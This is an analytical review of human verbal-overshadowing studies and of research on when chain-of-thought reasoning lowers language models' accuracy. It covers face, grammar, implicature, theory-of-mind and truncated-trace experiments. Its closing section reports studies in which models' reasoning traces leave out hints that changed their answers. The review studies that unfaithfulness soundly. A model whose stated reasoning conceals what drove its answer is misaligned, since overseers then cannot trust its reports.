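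The organizers ran the version with the smaller effect by mistake, after reversing two steps of the procedure. The difference between the versions shows that timing matters, but the reversal changed both how long people waited before describing the robber and how long they waited afterward, so the results can't separate the effects of the two delays. If the effect fades soon after the description, it would matter less in police work, because witnesses rarely describe a suspect immediately before a line-up.

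It is also unclear whether describing the robber damaged people's memory of him. Among people who failed to pick him out, those who had described him were more likely to say he was not there and less likely to choose an innocent person. Describing him may only have made them more cautious. The robber was always in the line-up, so caution could only lower their scores. Alogna and colleagues suggest adding line-ups without the robber, in which a cautious person would do better.

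*Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) discusses this explanation and two others. One is that people confuse their own inaccurate description with what they perceived. This fits a wine-tasting study in which describing a wine hurt recognition only among regular wine drinkers with no training, who could presumably taste more than they could put into words. The other is that describing something changes how people process whatever they look at next. That could explain why describing a car, in another experiment, made people worse at recognizing a face they had not described.

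For the model version, Liu and colleagues used an image generator to make 500 problems. Each showed a face and five candidates, one of which was another picture of the same person. All the faces in a problem matched the same description of race, gender, age, eyes and hair. In the chain-of-thought condition, the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step."

All six vision models scored lower with a chain of thought, and the loss was statistically reliable for five. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%. Two of the six scored below the 20% expected from guessing even without a chain of thought, often because they answered that all the pictures showed the same person, so their losses are not very informative.

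Forgetting cannot explain the loss in accuracy, because the first picture was still in the models' input when they chose. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to language, which captures fine visual differences poorly. If that were the whole explanation, the loss should be smaller when the faces are easy to tell apart in words. But when the candidates had different descriptions, GPT-4o scored 61% directly and 32% with a chain of thought, a loss of 29 points compared with 13 in the harder version. The easier version had only 100 problems, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but there is no sign that it shrank.

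Another possibility was that writing made the models lose track of which picture was which. The researchers tested this by showing GPT-4o only two pictures and asking whether they showed the same person. Accuracy still fell from 72% to 62% when the model wrote out its reasoning, so losing track of the pictures can't be the main problem.

### Judging strings from an artificial grammar

An artificial grammar is a network of points joined by arrows, each labeled with a letter. A string is grammatical if some path through the network spells it. *Post-encoding Verbalization Impairs Transfer on Artificial Grammar Tasks* (Fallshore and Schooler, 1993) used a grammar in which TSXS is grammatical and TPXS is not. People who memorize grammatical strings can often tell which new strings follow the same rules, though they can't say what the rules are.

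Fallshore and Schooler had 21 students memorize 15 strings without telling them that there were any rules. Ten then spent four minutes writing down the rules they had learned, while the other 11 wrote down the rules of a sport. All 21 then sorted 88 cards, half of which showed strings that followed the rules. Those who had written about the strings sorted 54% of the cards correctly, compared with 64% for the others and 50% expected from guessing. Both groups had learned the strings under the same conditions, so the writing must have affected how students used what they knew. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain with so few students. Other studies asked people to look for rules while learning, and only some found that this lowered performance.

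Liu and colleagues made 100 grammars and asked 44 questions about each. Each prompt listed 15 grammatical strings and asked whether a new string followed the same rules. Each ungrammatical string differed from a grammatical one by a single letter. The table compares the results with those from the face task for the four models that did both.

| Model | Faces: direct, chain of thought | Letter strings: direct, chain of thought |
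|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.0%, 51.2% | 87.5%, 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0%, 29.6% | 70.7%, 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0%, 54.6% | 68.0%, 62.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8%, 94.8% | 65.9%, 67.7% |
| Guessing | 20% | 50% |

Four Llama models also lost between 1.8 and 8.8 points on the letter strings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that did not lose accuracy.

The paper's figure of a 36.3-point loss comes from comparing two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7% on 440 of the questions, while GPT-4o answered the same questions directly and scored 94.0%. The researchers could not turn off o1-preview's reasoning to get direct answers from it, so the difference combines the effect of reasoning with any other differences between the models. A fairer comparison uses GPT-4o alone. On a set of 440 questions where it also scored 94.0% by answering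 directly, it scored 62.5% with a chain of thought, a loss of 31.5 points.

In one reasoning trace, GPT-4o rejected the grammatical string DGBDQC for being too short. It had written that all the examples were seven letters long, but several had only five or six. A direct answer doesn't commit the model to such a stated rule, and may draw on many small regularities at once, like which letters tend to follow which.

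Letter pairs are useful because changing one letter often creates a pair that the grammar never produces. Liu and colleagues therefore told GPT-4o to look for pairs in its written reasoning, but this raised its accuracy only to 68.4%. Having it write several lines of thought and vote on the best one did not help any more than this. Chain of thought still lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 12 to 17 percentage points when the grammar's network had four or five nodes instead of six. The drop disappeared only with three nodes, where GPT-4o answered everything correctly with or without chain of thought.

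Written reasoning could still work on this task. A model could write out every pair in the examples and check the new string against the list, which would catch many of the wrong strings. A model that did this reliably might be more accurate with a chain of thought than without one.

### Learning a rule that has exceptions

Asking people for explanations usually helps them learn, but it can hurt when the material contains arbitrary exceptions. Williams and colleagues (2013) had people learn which of two classes various vehicles belonged to. One feature predicted the class most of the time, and each vehicle also had a unique feature. People could get every answer right by memorizing each vehicle's class, but not by following the general pattern. Those who had to explain the classifications learned more slowly and made more errors, because they kept looking for a pattern.

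In the model version, each list had ten vehicles. Descriptions such as "drives on glaciers" or "used on safaris" suggested a cold or warm climate, which matched the class for about eight vehicles in ten. Each vehicle also had a unique license plate. The model classified one vehicle at a time and learned whether it was right. It repeated the list until it got all ten right in one pass or had completed 15 passes. Its earlier answers and the feedback stayed in the prompt, so from the second pass on, it could find the right answer by looking up the plate.

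GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to learn a list when it answered directly and 12.5 when it used a chain of thought. The 12.5 is an underestimate because the researchers counted lists the model never learned as 15 passes. With a chain of thought, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 2.3 passes to 6.4, and Claude 3 Opus from 2.4 to 5.5. GPT-4o's accuracy with a chain of thought leveled off at about eight vehicles out of ten, as it would if the model kept following the climate pattern. The chain of thought helped on the first pass, when there was nothing to look up.

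Liu and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought pushes the model toward general rules, as explaining does with people. In a follow-up experiment that complicates this conclusion, they replaced the license plate with a plate type, 0 or 1, that always matched the class. This created a general rule that had no exceptions and was easy to put into words. GPT-4o learned the lists in 1.8 passes when it answered directly, but with a chain of thought it failed to learn 29 of 30 lists within seven passes. When it reasons in writing, the model seems to favor features that make sense as an explanation, such as climate, even over an arbitrary feature that predicts the class perfectly.

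The researchers also tried telling GPT-4o what to look at, using the original license plates.

| Instruction added to the prompt | Direct: average passes | Chain of thought: average passes | Lists learned with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 12.5 | Not reported |
| Focus on the license plate | 4.2 | 10.5 | 11 of 30 |
| Check for an earlier vehicle with the same plate | 2.2 | 3.6 | 14 of 15 |
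| Both | 2.0 | 2.0 | 15 of 15 |

With both instructions, the disadvantage disappeared. GPT-4o can therefore look up a plate while writing out its reasoning, so the problem was what it wrote about without those instructions. But the instructions gave away the solution, and only someone who already understood the task could have written them. On the letter strings, by contrast, telling GPT-4o what to look for recovered little of the lost accuracy.

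### Three tasks on which models did not follow people

**Logical inconsistency.** The statements "If A, then it is always the case that B" and "A, but it is not the case that B" can't both be true. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012) found that people were worse at noticing such conflicts after explaining how both statements could be true. In a version of the task for language models, a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of sentences and from 51.4% to 94.3% on another. Llama 3.1 70B gained 26 and 32 points on the same sets.

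Liu and colleagues point out that Khemlani and Johnson-Laird deliberately recruited people with no training in logic, whereas models are trained on a great deal of formal logic. This reasonably explains why reasoning helped GPT-4o and Llama, but not why Claude 3 Opus lost between 3 and 8 points on every set or why Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about 5 points on two of the three, since these models were presumably trained on plenty of logic too. Part of the difference may be that GPT-4o and Llama had more room to improve, because their accuracy was close to chance when they answered directly, while Gemini's was already 73% on one set.

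**Tilted glasses.** Schwartz and Black (1999) showed people a glass of water and an empty glass of a different shape, and asked how full the empty glass should be for the water in both to reach the rim at the same angle of tilt. People do better if they imagine tilting the glasses than if they reason in words. Five vision models, choosing from four marked levels, got 35% to 42% right when they answered directly. Chain of thought changed their scores by +2 to −8 points, but none of the changes was statistically reliable.

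The researchers suggest that the models have no experience of movement to draw on, so reasoning in words displaced nothing useful. This is plausible, but the test was too small to establish that reasoning had no effect, since with 100 problems per model a real loss of eight points could easily look like chance. The problem also has an exact solution. For a glass that is at least half full, the angle depends only on the distance from the water to the rim, divided by the width of the glass. A model that could measure the picture accurately might therefore gain from writing out the calculation.

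**Choosing a flat.** Dijksterhuis (2004) showed people 48 statements about four flats, each for a few seconds. People who then did a distracting task chose the best flat more often than people who thought about the choice. Psychologists have since disputed this result, and a large replication by Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) found no advantage for distraction. If thinking doesn't reliably make people choose worse, there was no human effect for the models to reproduce.

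The models read 80 statements about each flat. When the best flat was clearly better than the rest, chain of thought raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81% to 95%, Claude 3 Opus's from 72% to 84% and GPT-4o's from 80% to 87%. When the flats were closer in quality, chain of thought still helped both Claude models but slightly lowered GPT-4o's accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell as low as 5% because it often gave no answer.

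People had to remember the statements, whereas the models could reread them. The prompt also listed how much the tenant liked or disliked each quality, so a model could pick the best flat by adding up the ratings, and Liu and colleagues found the models doing this in their traces. The gain may therefore be another case of written steps helping with arithmetic. If so, it is weak evidence about how models weigh up a choice without being given ratings.

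### Insight problems and preferences

In an insight problem, people tend to get stuck on an unhelpful way of seeing the problem and then find the solution suddenly. One example is turning a triangle of ten coins upside down by moving only three of them. In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) proposed that some of the mental work behind such solutions never becomes conscious. If so, talking would draw attention to what people can report and away from the solution.

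Students in the first experiment were stopped two minutes into each problem and either wrote down how they had been trying to solve it or did a crossword. Those who wrote solved 36% of the problems overall, and those who did the crossword solved 46%. A repeat of the experiment gave 37% and 48%. Students who worked without interruption solved 51%, so the crossword had not helped by giving people a rest from the problem.

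In two further experiments, students thought aloud after being told not to plan what they said. In the larger experiment, their solution rate on insight problems was 35 percentage points lower than that of silent students, but they did about as well on ordinary logic problems. If talking simply used up attention, it should have hurt performance on both. Other students received a hint that they might be stuck in the wrong approach. The hint didn't prevent the drop on insight problems among those who thought aloud, and they did worse on the logic problems as well. Schooler and colleagues suggest that the hint led people to treat every problem as if it required insight.

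A loss of 35 points is far larger than the average effect of thinking aloud, but it comes from groups of about 20 students who each attempted three insight problems. At least two of the three were spatial, while the logic problems were mostly verbal. The students may have had trouble putting spatial ideas into words, whether or not the problem required an insight.

*Verbalization and problem solving* (Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty) tested whether thinking aloud lowers performance on insight problems or on spatial ones. It used 32 problems, eight each of spatial insight, verbal insight, spatial non-insight and verbal non-insight. Forty people worked silently and 40 thought aloud. Those who thought aloud did worse on 14 of the 16 spatial problems but only three of the 16 verbal ones. Insight made no difference, as they did worse on nine of the 16 insight problems and eight of the 16 others.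 Most of the differences on single problems were small, so the evidence comes from the pattern across all 32.

Several other studies have also failed to find that thinking aloud harms insight. Ball, Marsh and colleagues (2015) list six, published between 2004 and 2014, in *When distraction helps*, and note that the effect seems to have faded as more researchers tested it. Their own experiment suggests that time limits may account for some of the disagreement. They gave 96 people three spatial insight problems, with seven and a half minutes for each. People who thought aloud were behind at the midpoint and for some time after it, but had caught up by the end. With a shorter time limit, the same delay would have lowered their scores.

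Ball and colleagues also had some people repeat a series of numbers aloud while they worked, and had others listen to a series of numbers. Both groups did better than people who worked in silence. The researchers think that people normally talk to themselves silently as they work, that this inner speech interferes with insight, and that the numbers blocked it. If so, people in a silent control group are also thinking in words, and comparing them with people who think aloud measures the effect of speaking but may miss much of the effect of verbal thinking.

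Giving reasons can also change what people say they like. In a 1991 study by Wilson and Schooler, people tasted and rated several strawberry jams, some after writing down their reasons. The ratings of people who gave no reasons agreed quite well with those of professional tasters from *Consumer Reports*, while the ratings of people who gave reasons showed little agreement. The second group's ratings did match their written reasons, so they apparently gave more weight to the qualities they could name.

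Whether giving reasons worsened people's judgments of the jams depends on whether the professional tasters' ratings are the right standard. Someone may disagree with the professionals and still be right about which jam they enjoy. The study is stronger evidence that giving reasons changes preferences than that it makes them mistaken. A related experiment by Sieck, Quinn and Schooler had a firmer standard. People judged whether pairs of stories shared an underlying structure or only superficial details such as names and places. Those who gave reasons were worse at telling the difference.

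### Ericsson's reply

In *Towards a procedure for eliciting verbal expression of non‐verbal experience without reactivity*, Ericsson (2002) argues that verbal overshadowing is not evidence against thinking aloud, because the experimenters told people what to describe. In the face studies, people had to describe each feature in as much detail as possible and keep going for five minutes. Someone who remembers little more than a beard and dark eyes will soon run out of thoughts to report and have to come up with more.

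The wording of the instructions seems to matter. Chin and Schooler describe a study by Meissner, Brigham and Kelley in which the effect was strongest when people had to fill 25 lines with description, even if they were guessing. Ericsson's objection also applies to most of the other human studies in which verbalizing lowered performance. Fallshore and Schooler asked for rules, Williams and colleagues for explanations, and Wilson and Schooler for reasons. These are all directed reports, which can improve or worsen performance under Ericsson and Simon's theory.

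The objection is weaker against the last two insight experiments, where people were told to say whatever came to mind. Ericsson and Simon noted that these instructions also mentioned "anything you read" and "questions you ask yourself," which may have led people to reread the problem and become more attached to their first interpretation. Other critics pointed out that the students had practiced on only one problem, which required no insight. Either the wording or the limited practice might explain the result, but testing this would require an experiment that varied one or the other.

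Ali and Peebles (2013) report another possible counterexample in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*. They gave 60 psychology students six line graphs, each relating three variables. Some students thought aloud while interpreting each graph, while others studied it in silence and then explained what they had understood. The silent group interpreted more graphs correctly. Students who thought aloud and then gave a summary did not do reliably better than those who only thought aloud, so summarizing at the end does not explain the silent group's advantage.

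Each group had only 15 students, and the researchers scored what people said, so the measure of performance was not independent of the verbal report. Still, reading graphs is a common test task, and much of the information in a graph is spatial. These results, along with those from Gilhooly and colleagues, are a reason to include a silent control when testing items that rely on diagrams or mental images, even if the instructions ask only for thinking aloud.

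Ericsson's reply is less reassuring about models, because a chain-of-thought prompt is more like a directed report than like thinking aloud. The human studies that Ericsson sets aside are therefore the most relevant to models.

### How far the parallel goes

Liu and colleagues tested whether human failures are a good guide to where chain of thought will do harm. Their six tasks gave 50 comparisons between direct answers and chain of thought. They compared these results with 378 comparisons from the experiments by Sprague and colleagues, which covered mathematics, common sense and many other subjects. They drew 50 of the 378 at random, 100,000 times. None of these samples had a worse average result for chain of thought than the six tasks did, and only 11 had at least as many comparisons in which chain of thought did worse than direct answers.

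This result is weaker than it looks because the test treats the 50 comparisons as independent. Fifteen come from the logic task, 12 from the flats task and nine from the letter-string task. If one task happens to suit chain of thought badly, most models that attempt it will do worse, and the test will count each as separate evidence. The researchers chose six tasks, so the evidence for their method of choosing tasks is closer to six observations than to 50.

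The average loss was also smaller than the test suggests. The paper gives accuracy figures for all the comparisons except the three for the vehicles. Across these 47, chain of thought lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.3 percentage points, because large gains on logic nearly canceled the losses elsewhere. Without the three comparisons in which Llama often failed to choose a flat, the average was a gain of 1.9 points. The samples from Sprague and colleagues show much better results because they include mathematics, where chain of thought helps most, so almost any set of tasks with little calculation would compare poorly with them. A more demanding test would compare the six tasks with others that require little calculation but on which reasoning in words has not been found to lower people's accuracy.

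The parallel between people and models is more convincing when it predicts both the harm and the exceptions. The explanations for the logic, glasses and flats tasks all rely on a difference between people and models, such as training in logic or the ability to reread. But researchers who can look for such a difference after seeing the results can explain any outcome. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the tasks may instead have removed whatever causes people to fail. To test the parallel, researchers could choose new tasks, write down the ones on which reasoning should lower accuracy, and only then run the models.

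All the models in the study date from 2024. Current reasoning models write much longer traces and correct more of their own mistakes, so the three accuracy losses may have changed by different amounts. The loss on vehicles looks easiest to overcome, since a three-sentence instruction was enough for GPT-4o. A model that checks its work might also find that not every example string has seven letters. The loss on faces is harder to predict, because nobody has established why written reasoning caused it.

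The 2026 studies of counting and sentiment found that reasoning can still lower newer models' accuracy on some tasks. Neither study was designed to test tasks on which reasoning in words lowers people's accuracy, so they do not show whether it still lowers models' accuracy on those same tasks.

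## The same model with thinking on and off: which answers change

Experiments with people can rarely show how a request for reasoning affects the answer to a particular question. Someone who has solved a problem silently will remember it when solving it again aloud, so researchers usually compare different people, who also differ in ability. A researcher can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, because nothing carries over from one run to the next unless someone puts it in the prompt. Turning thinking on or off also leaves the model's weights unchanged. If a model answers yes in 28 of 30 runs with thinking off and in 3 of 30 with thinking on, turning thinking on has changed the answer to that question.

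Switching thinking on or off is still an imperfect experiment because it can also change the hidden formatting around the question. In some models, thinking can't be turned off, so researchers compare low and high reasoning effort instead, or insert an empty reasoning block, which may never have appeared in the model's training.

### What "some" means

A listener who hears "Some boys play" usually concludes that not all of them do. The sentence would still be true if every boy played, but a speaker who knew that would normally have said "all." The sentence has two acceptable readings, the literal "at least some" and the fuller "some but not all."

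Psychologists disagree about whether it takes more work to read "some" as "some but not all" or as "some and possibly all." Adults who reject "Some elephants are mammals," because all elephants are, respond more slowly than those who accept it, and rejections are less common under time pressure. If adding "not all" takes effort, a model that thinks longer should add it more often. On another theory, people add "not all" automatically and drop it when the context or a check of the literal meaning counts against it, so more thinking might make a model more literal.

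Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, tested these predictions on 40 open reasoning models. They gave each model sentences such as "Some boys play" and asked whether it would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all boys play." Thinking lowered the share of "yes" answers from about 30% to almost zero in Qwen3-8B (a drop of 28.2 points, 95% interval 16.7 to 41.0) and from about 65% to 15% in Qwen3-32B (a drop of 51.3 points). These figures come from fewer than 35 sentences, but on a set of 300 the drops were 37.7 and 55.6 points. With thinking on, both models were also less likely to take "or" to mean "not both."

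Thinking reliably made 30 of the 40 models read "some," "or" or both more literally. Chance alone would produce about two such shifts in 80 tests. Four models moved the other way, five showed no reliable change, and one shifted only when it had to answer yes or no. OpenAI's GPT-5, which was not among the 40, also read "some" more literally at high effort than at minimal effort, by 20.6 points.

DeepSeek-V4 was an exception. Turning thinking on raised its "not all" reading by 8.9 points in the Pro version and 16.9 in the Flash version. But Kou and colleagues gave it only yes-or-no questions, so thinking may just have made it more likely to answer yes. That seems to explain much of a similar rise in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered yes more often even when the researchers removed the speaker's sentence.

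A growing preference for "no" could also look like a more literal reading of "some." To check, the researchers asked some models a reversed question: after the speaker's statement, is it still open whether the second statement is true? Here "no" is the answer that fits "not all." Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b became more literal on this question too, so a preference for "no" can't explain their shift. For Qwen3-8B, however, thinking raised "not all" answers to the reversed question by 22.7 points, which means it said "no" more often to both questions. Part of its 28-point drop may therefore be unrelated to how it understands "some."

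The researchers also gave the models three options instead of yes or no, and 21 of 24 models still became more literal on at least one of the two words. Qwen3-8B dropped by 34 points on "some." This format has a different weakness, because the models have to judge whether the second sentence must be true if the first is. That is close to a logic question, and the literal answer is arguably right.

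Thinking made the models more literal in some cases but not all. In Qwen3-8B, it raised accuracy by 10.7 points on figurative language and by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers. In one item from that set, someone answers "Do you want a new challenge?" by saying how bored they have been at work, and the model must work out that this means yes. On a smaller set of indirect answers, the gain of 6.5 points was not reliable. The literal shift also varied across logical words. Kou and colleagues had registered a prediction that also covered modal verbs, and in Qwen3-14B the combined result changed by only +0.5 points.

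### Why accuracy can miss the change

If a test accepts only one reading, its answer key determines whether the shift counts as a gain or a loss. Kou and colleagues reran a benchmark called ImplicatureX, which tests whether a model picks up an implied meaning and whether it notices when the speaker takes one back, as in "Some boys play; in fact, all of them do." Thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's score for picking up "not all" and similar meanings from 100% to 65.2%, but raised its score for noticing retractions from 46.4% to 94.2%. The average of the two scores rose by 6.5 points, so a search for lost accuracy like the one by Liu and colleagues could easily miss the drop.

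Sometimes the situation favors one reading. "Some of the tests failed" suggests "not all" if the speaker has checked every test, but much less so if they have seen only a few results. Most of the models made little use of this information. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, which gave the "not all" reading 84.0 points more often when the speaker had checked everything. At high effort, the difference shrank to 62.5 points. The extra reasoning made the model less sensitive to what the speaker knew, which should affect the answer. This is a better reason to call the change harmful than the literal readings alone.

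### Cutting the reasoning short

Kou and colleagues tested where in a reasoning trace the reading changes. They cut a complete trace after its first t tokens, closed the reasoning there and made the model answer. They repeated this for several values of t up to 2,048 and plotted the share of "not all" answers at each cut. With t = 0, Qwen3-8B gave the "not all" reading 35.8% of the time, close to its 38.8% with thinking off, so the procedure itself has little effect.

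The figure had risen to 52.0% after 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, and had fallen to 1.1% by the end of the trace. The researchers describe this as the model first entertaining the "not all" reading and then canceling it.

They found the same rise and fall when they limited thinking in new runs instead of cutting up old ones. The table shows how Qwen3-8B's readings differed from those with thinking off.

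| Limit on thinking | "Some" as "not all" | "Or" as "not both" |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | +37.2 points | +4.0 points |
| 512 tokens | +5.1 points | −15.2 points |
| 1,024 tokens | −21.8 points | −31.3 points |
| Model stops by itself | −28.2 points | −36.4 points |

The rise of 37.2 points is more than twice the 16.2-point rise from cutting complete traces. In the limited runs, the thinking ended with a stock sentence about the user's limited time, which may have encouraged a quick, everyday interpretation, although leaving it out made little difference at 1,024 tokens. The two experiments also used different sets of sentences, which may explain part of the gap.

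A forced answer shows how the model would answer if it stopped reasoning at that point. Finding out whether the model already held that opinion requires methods that examine its internal state. The model also doesn't simply repeat the last thing it wrote. When the researchers cut one trace about "Some elephants are mammals" right after the words "maybe the answer is No," the model answered yes.

Kou and colleagues also found that in 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's individual traces about "some," at least one early cut gave "not all" and the final answer was literal. This figure probably overstates how often the model leaned toward "not all" early on, because each trace had up to eight cuts. With eight cuts and an independent 10% chance of a stray "not all" at each, 57% of traces would contain at least one. The average curve is better evidence of an early lean, because stray answers alone would not make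 it rise and then fall. But some models have no early rise. In Qwen3-32B, the "not all" reading had already dropped by 17 points after 128 tokens.

The opening of a reasoning trace can influence the model's answer. When the researchers opened Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, its rate of "not all" readings rose from 1.3% to 44.9%. A neutral sentence of the same length raised it only to 11.5%. The effect of content was much less clear in Qwen3-8B, where the sentence about intent raised the rate from zero to 12.8% and a sentence about checking the strict meaning raised it to 9.0%.

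Comparing a model's answers with thinking on and off can't reveal how training has already changed its direct answers. OLMo-3, another open model, gave the "not all" reading in 75.6% of its direct answers before it was trained on examples of written reasoning, and in 39.7% afterward. For a small Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the share rose from 41.0% to 85.9%.

### Correct answers lost along the way

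In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) applied a prefix method to questions with one right answer. They cut each trace at its line breaks, forced an answer after every step, and counted the questions that a model got right at some point but wrong at the end.

| Model and test | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Right at some point, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
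| Qwen3, GPQA (advanced science) | 37.0% | 55.8% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 25.0% | 58.3% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 33.3% |

Thinking helped by 19 to 33 points overall, even though the models gave wrong final answers to many questions they had answered correctly along the way.

Some of those correct answers were probably luck. GPQA is multiple choice, and Qwen3's traces averaged 125 steps, so a model that wavers between four options is likely to land on the right one at least once. Luck is much less likely to explain the AIME results, because answers there can be any whole number from 0 to 999, though the test has only 30 problems. Caldarella and colleagues also found that models working with images lost correct answers more often on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%),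 the reverse of what we would expect from guessing. The free-form questions may have been harder in other ways, so this comparison doesn't rule out luck.

In one example, a model is shown a food web and asked which animal would decrease if the gulls disappeared. It first answers krill, which is correct, but later changes to herring, although herring would increase according to its own explanation. A separate model classified the image models' failures and attributed most of them to faulty logic or misread pictures, and few to arithmetic.

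If Qwen3 had always stopped at its first correct answer, it would have scored 77.9% on GPQA and 91.7% on AIME, but knowing when to stop would require the answer key. Caldarella and colleagues tested a rule on the image models that doesn't require one, which was to stop once the answer had stayed the same for five steps. This lowered average accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%, and waiting for only two steps lowered it to 63.2%. The reasoning that these rules cut off must have corrected more answers than it spoiled. Wang and Reid found that extra length made almost no difference to average accuracy on MATH-500, possibly because corrected and spoiled answers nearly cancelled out.

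### Palindromes, beliefs and bad statistics

Thinking can also change answers almost entirely in one direction. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simple operations with letters, such as deciding whether a string reads the same backward. When the prompt included four solved examples, Qwen3.6-27B got 95.2% of 800 strings right with thinking off and 88.6% with thinking on. The published statistics imply that thinking made 55 correct answers wrong and fixed only two errors.

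Almost all the new errors were palindromes that the model failed to recognize. It missed 9% of them with thinking off and 23% with thinking on, possibly because a single slip in spelling out the letters makes a palindrome look wrong but rarely makes another string look like a palindrome. That can't be the whole explanation, because thinking raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt contained no examples. The examples showed answers without reasoning, so they may have worked better with thinking off. Another model, Gemma4-31B, did about equally well with thinking on and off on the four easiest tasks, where it had little room to improve.

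*To Think or Not To Think, that is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel, on three benchmarks. In HiToM, the model has to say where one character thinks another thinks an object is, with up to four such layers and some characters who lie. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wider range of mental states.

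| Test | Qwen3-8B: off, on | Qwen3-32B: off, on |
|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8%, 48.1% | 58.6%, 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 70.5%, 64.8% | 73.2%, 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 67.4%, 72.9% | 75.4%, 77.5% |

On the hardest HiToM questions, Qwen3-32B got 58 right in both modes, 49 only with thinking on and 39 only with it off. Turning thinking on therefore added ten correct answers overall, but 88 questions changed between right and wrong. Gong and colleagues take this as a sign that the two modes have complementary strengths. That may be true, but if the model was partly guessing, two runs would also succeed on different questions. Comparing two runs with thinking on would show how much of the switching comes from guesswork.

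They also conclude that long reasoning makes models fail on difficult questions about beliefs. They base this partly on DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM, which were mostly very long. But some of those responses may have been cut off before reaching an answer. Where possible, the researchers limited each response to 2,048 tokens, or about 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's errors cluster in that range. If Qwen3-8B had the same problem, that would help explain why its score rose to 70.6% when the researchers stopped its thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. The limit less obviously explains why the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at its lowest effort setting to 69.3% at its highest.

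Whether thinking helped depended on the answer format. With a list of options, thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's score on HiToM by about eight points. When the researchers removed the list, thinking raised the score from 51.0% to 62.9%. The researchers think the options led the model to look for reasons to pick one instead of following the story. A long list also gives a model more to write about, which would make it more likely to reach the token limit.

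In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) found that models were influenced by impossible statistics they could usually spot, whether reasoning was on or off. The models read a work chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. One source might describe a sound method but report an impossible statistic, such as a customer retention rate between 74.97% and 75.03% based on only 2,400 customers. When asked to review that claim by itself, the models nearly always spotted the problem. In the chat, when nobody else agreed with the source, an impossible statistic still added about 74% as much influence as a valid one.

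A model can notice a problem while reasoning and still not correct its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible retention figure in 29% of its traces, but still endorsed the source in about half of those. In one, it called the range suspicious and then estimated 52% to 55%, close to that source's 49% and far from the roughly 82% that the others gave.

### Where the studies agree and conflict

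Several of these results fit the idea that thinking favors whatever a model can check in writing, such as whether "some" strictly rules out "all," or whether letters match one by one. Checking helps when it suits the question and the model does it correctly. This idea would also explain the gains in mathematics, but not why the models seldom acted on an impossible statistic. They could have checked that in writing too, and they did recognize it as impossible when they saw it alone.

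Results conflict on whether thinking helps with social understanding. Gong and colleagues conclude that the benefits of reasoning in mathematics and code don't fully carry over to social tasks, while Kou and colleagues found that thinking improves the interpretation of indirect answers. Tang's (2026) results in *BrainBench* agree with the second finding. On 100 short trick questions, thinking raised overall accuracy by only about three points in both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but by 26.7 and 33.3 points, respectively, on questions about social intent. Each category has just five questions, so one question can move a score by 20 points, and GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on everyday physics. Still, thinking also helped both Qwen models on ToMBench, the broadest of the three theory-of-mind tests. "Social" is probably too loose a category to predict the effect of thinking. Following four layers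 of belief in a HiToM story mostly requires keeping track of them, which has little in common with recognizing that someone who answers a question by complaining of boredom means yes.

Studies also disagree about whether stopping early helps. For questions about what a speaker means by "some" or "or," Kou and colleagues took the answer after the first 128 tokens, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy on one set rose from 1.2% to 20.5%. The stopping rules that Caldarella and colleagues tried made accuracy worse. The results differ because Kou's team knew in advance which way longer reasoning would push the answer, and counted "not all" as the correct reading of "some." If the answer key had required the literal reading, stopping early would have lowered accuracy.

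## Whether a reasoning trace describes how the model answers without one

When thinking changes a model's answer, the trace can't explain the answer it replaced. When the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, it is tempting to read the trace as an account of both runs. That reading depends on two premises:

1. The trace shows how the model solved the item in the run where it wrote the trace.
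2. The model solves the item the same way when it answers directly.

A reasoning trace shows how the model answers directly if the trace is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes the process that produced the answer, and if asking for reasoning did not change that process.

It is hard for a reasoning trace to show how the model reached its answer without also changing how the model reached it. If the model settles on an answer before it starts writing, asking for the trace probably changes little, but the trace is weaker evidence of how the model got there. If the written steps produce the answer, the trace is better evidence of how the model answered in that run. But it is then weaker evidence of how the model answers directly, because a direct answer has no written steps.

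### Influences that traces leave out

Much of the work on the first premise builds on experiments with hints. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing cues to prompts, such as a claim that an expert favored a particular answer. The cues swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned them. Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often reasoning models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same kinds of hints to 12 open reasoning models and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

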